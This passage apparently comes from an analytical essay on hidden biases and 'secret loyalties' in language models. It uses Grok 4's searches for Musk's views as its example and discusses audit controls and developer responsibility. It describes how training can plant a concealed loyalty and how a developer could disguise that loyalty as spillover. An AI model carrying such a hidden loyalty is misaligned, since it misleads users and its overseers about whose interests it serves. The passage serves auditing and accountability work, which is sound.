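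xAI changed the system prompt to tell the model that its answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. As The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports, a note in the prompt added that relying on developers' public statements was not the desired policy "for a truth-seeking AI", and that xAI was working on a fix to the model itself.

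xAI's account is plausible. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* shows that an assigned identity is enough to make a model prefer the matching company, and the step from "xAI built me" to "what does xAI's owner think?" needs no text that praises Musk. The search was also in plain view of users, which is not what one would expect from an attempt at concealment. But xAI has an obvious interest in the innocent explanation, and it did not publish the training data that would confirm it. The change to the prompt doesn't help to decide either, since an instruction to ignore Musk's views could suppress the searches whatever had caused them.

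Outsiders could have learned more about the cause from matched controls, such as telling Grok 4 that another company had built it. If the cause was the model's knowledge of its maker, it should then have searched for that company's views. If xAI had trained it to defer to Musk in particular, it should have kept searching for his posts. Outsiders could also give another developer's model the same search tools and check whether it looks up that developer's chief executive.

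The position paper on secret loyalties cites a deployed model, evidently Grok 4, that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This would be a secret loyalty under Forethought's definition only if somebody had intended it. Intent is irrelevant under the position paper's own definition, so the dispute would be about whether the search counts as undisclosed when users can read it in the model's reasoning.

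### What a developer may still have to answer for

Spillover is a legitimate defence for a developer accused of intending a bias. In the worked example, once the auditor had tested both companies, training about A explained the results better than training about B. An accusation based on the first finding alone would probably have been false. Some commentators inferred a hostile purpose from DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, although political training could have produced it without one. Auditors can avoid this mistake by reporting what the model does separately from how likely each explanation is.

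A developer that secretly trained a model to favour entity A still has to explain that bias, even if the auditor first noticed a bias toward a related entity, B. If the same parent company owns both A and B, it gains from both biases, so it matters little which one the training texts named. A developer could also train on A because it expects B to benefit. The bias toward B would then be intended, even though a search of the training data for B would find nothing.

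Developers may also be responsible for effects they didn't want but could have foreseen. Training a model about one entity can change how it treats closely related ones, which is no longer surprising, and checking for this takes little work. A developer that trains on favourable texts about a brand can ask the model the same questions about a dozen competitors and sister brands before and after training. A developer that skips this check has a weaker excuse than one that ran it and missed something.

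Developers cannot foresee every such bias, however, because language models and machine-learning researchers have both done poorly at predicting how a dataset will change a model. It would be harsh to blame a developer for failing to predict that musical taste would affect answers about immigration. Developers should therefore be most responsible for biases about closely related entities, and less responsible as the relation becomes more distant. Once somebody reports a bias, though, a developer who leaves it in place is choosing to do so, whatever caused it.

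A developer can also abuse this defence by passing off a deliberate bias as an accident, which is easier the more often biases arise by accident. Outsiders usually can't check the claim, but the developer can, because it has the checkpoints, the training data and the records of who added the data. A developer that blames a bias toward B on training about A should at least be able to produce the texts about A, and preferably the results of repeating the training without them.
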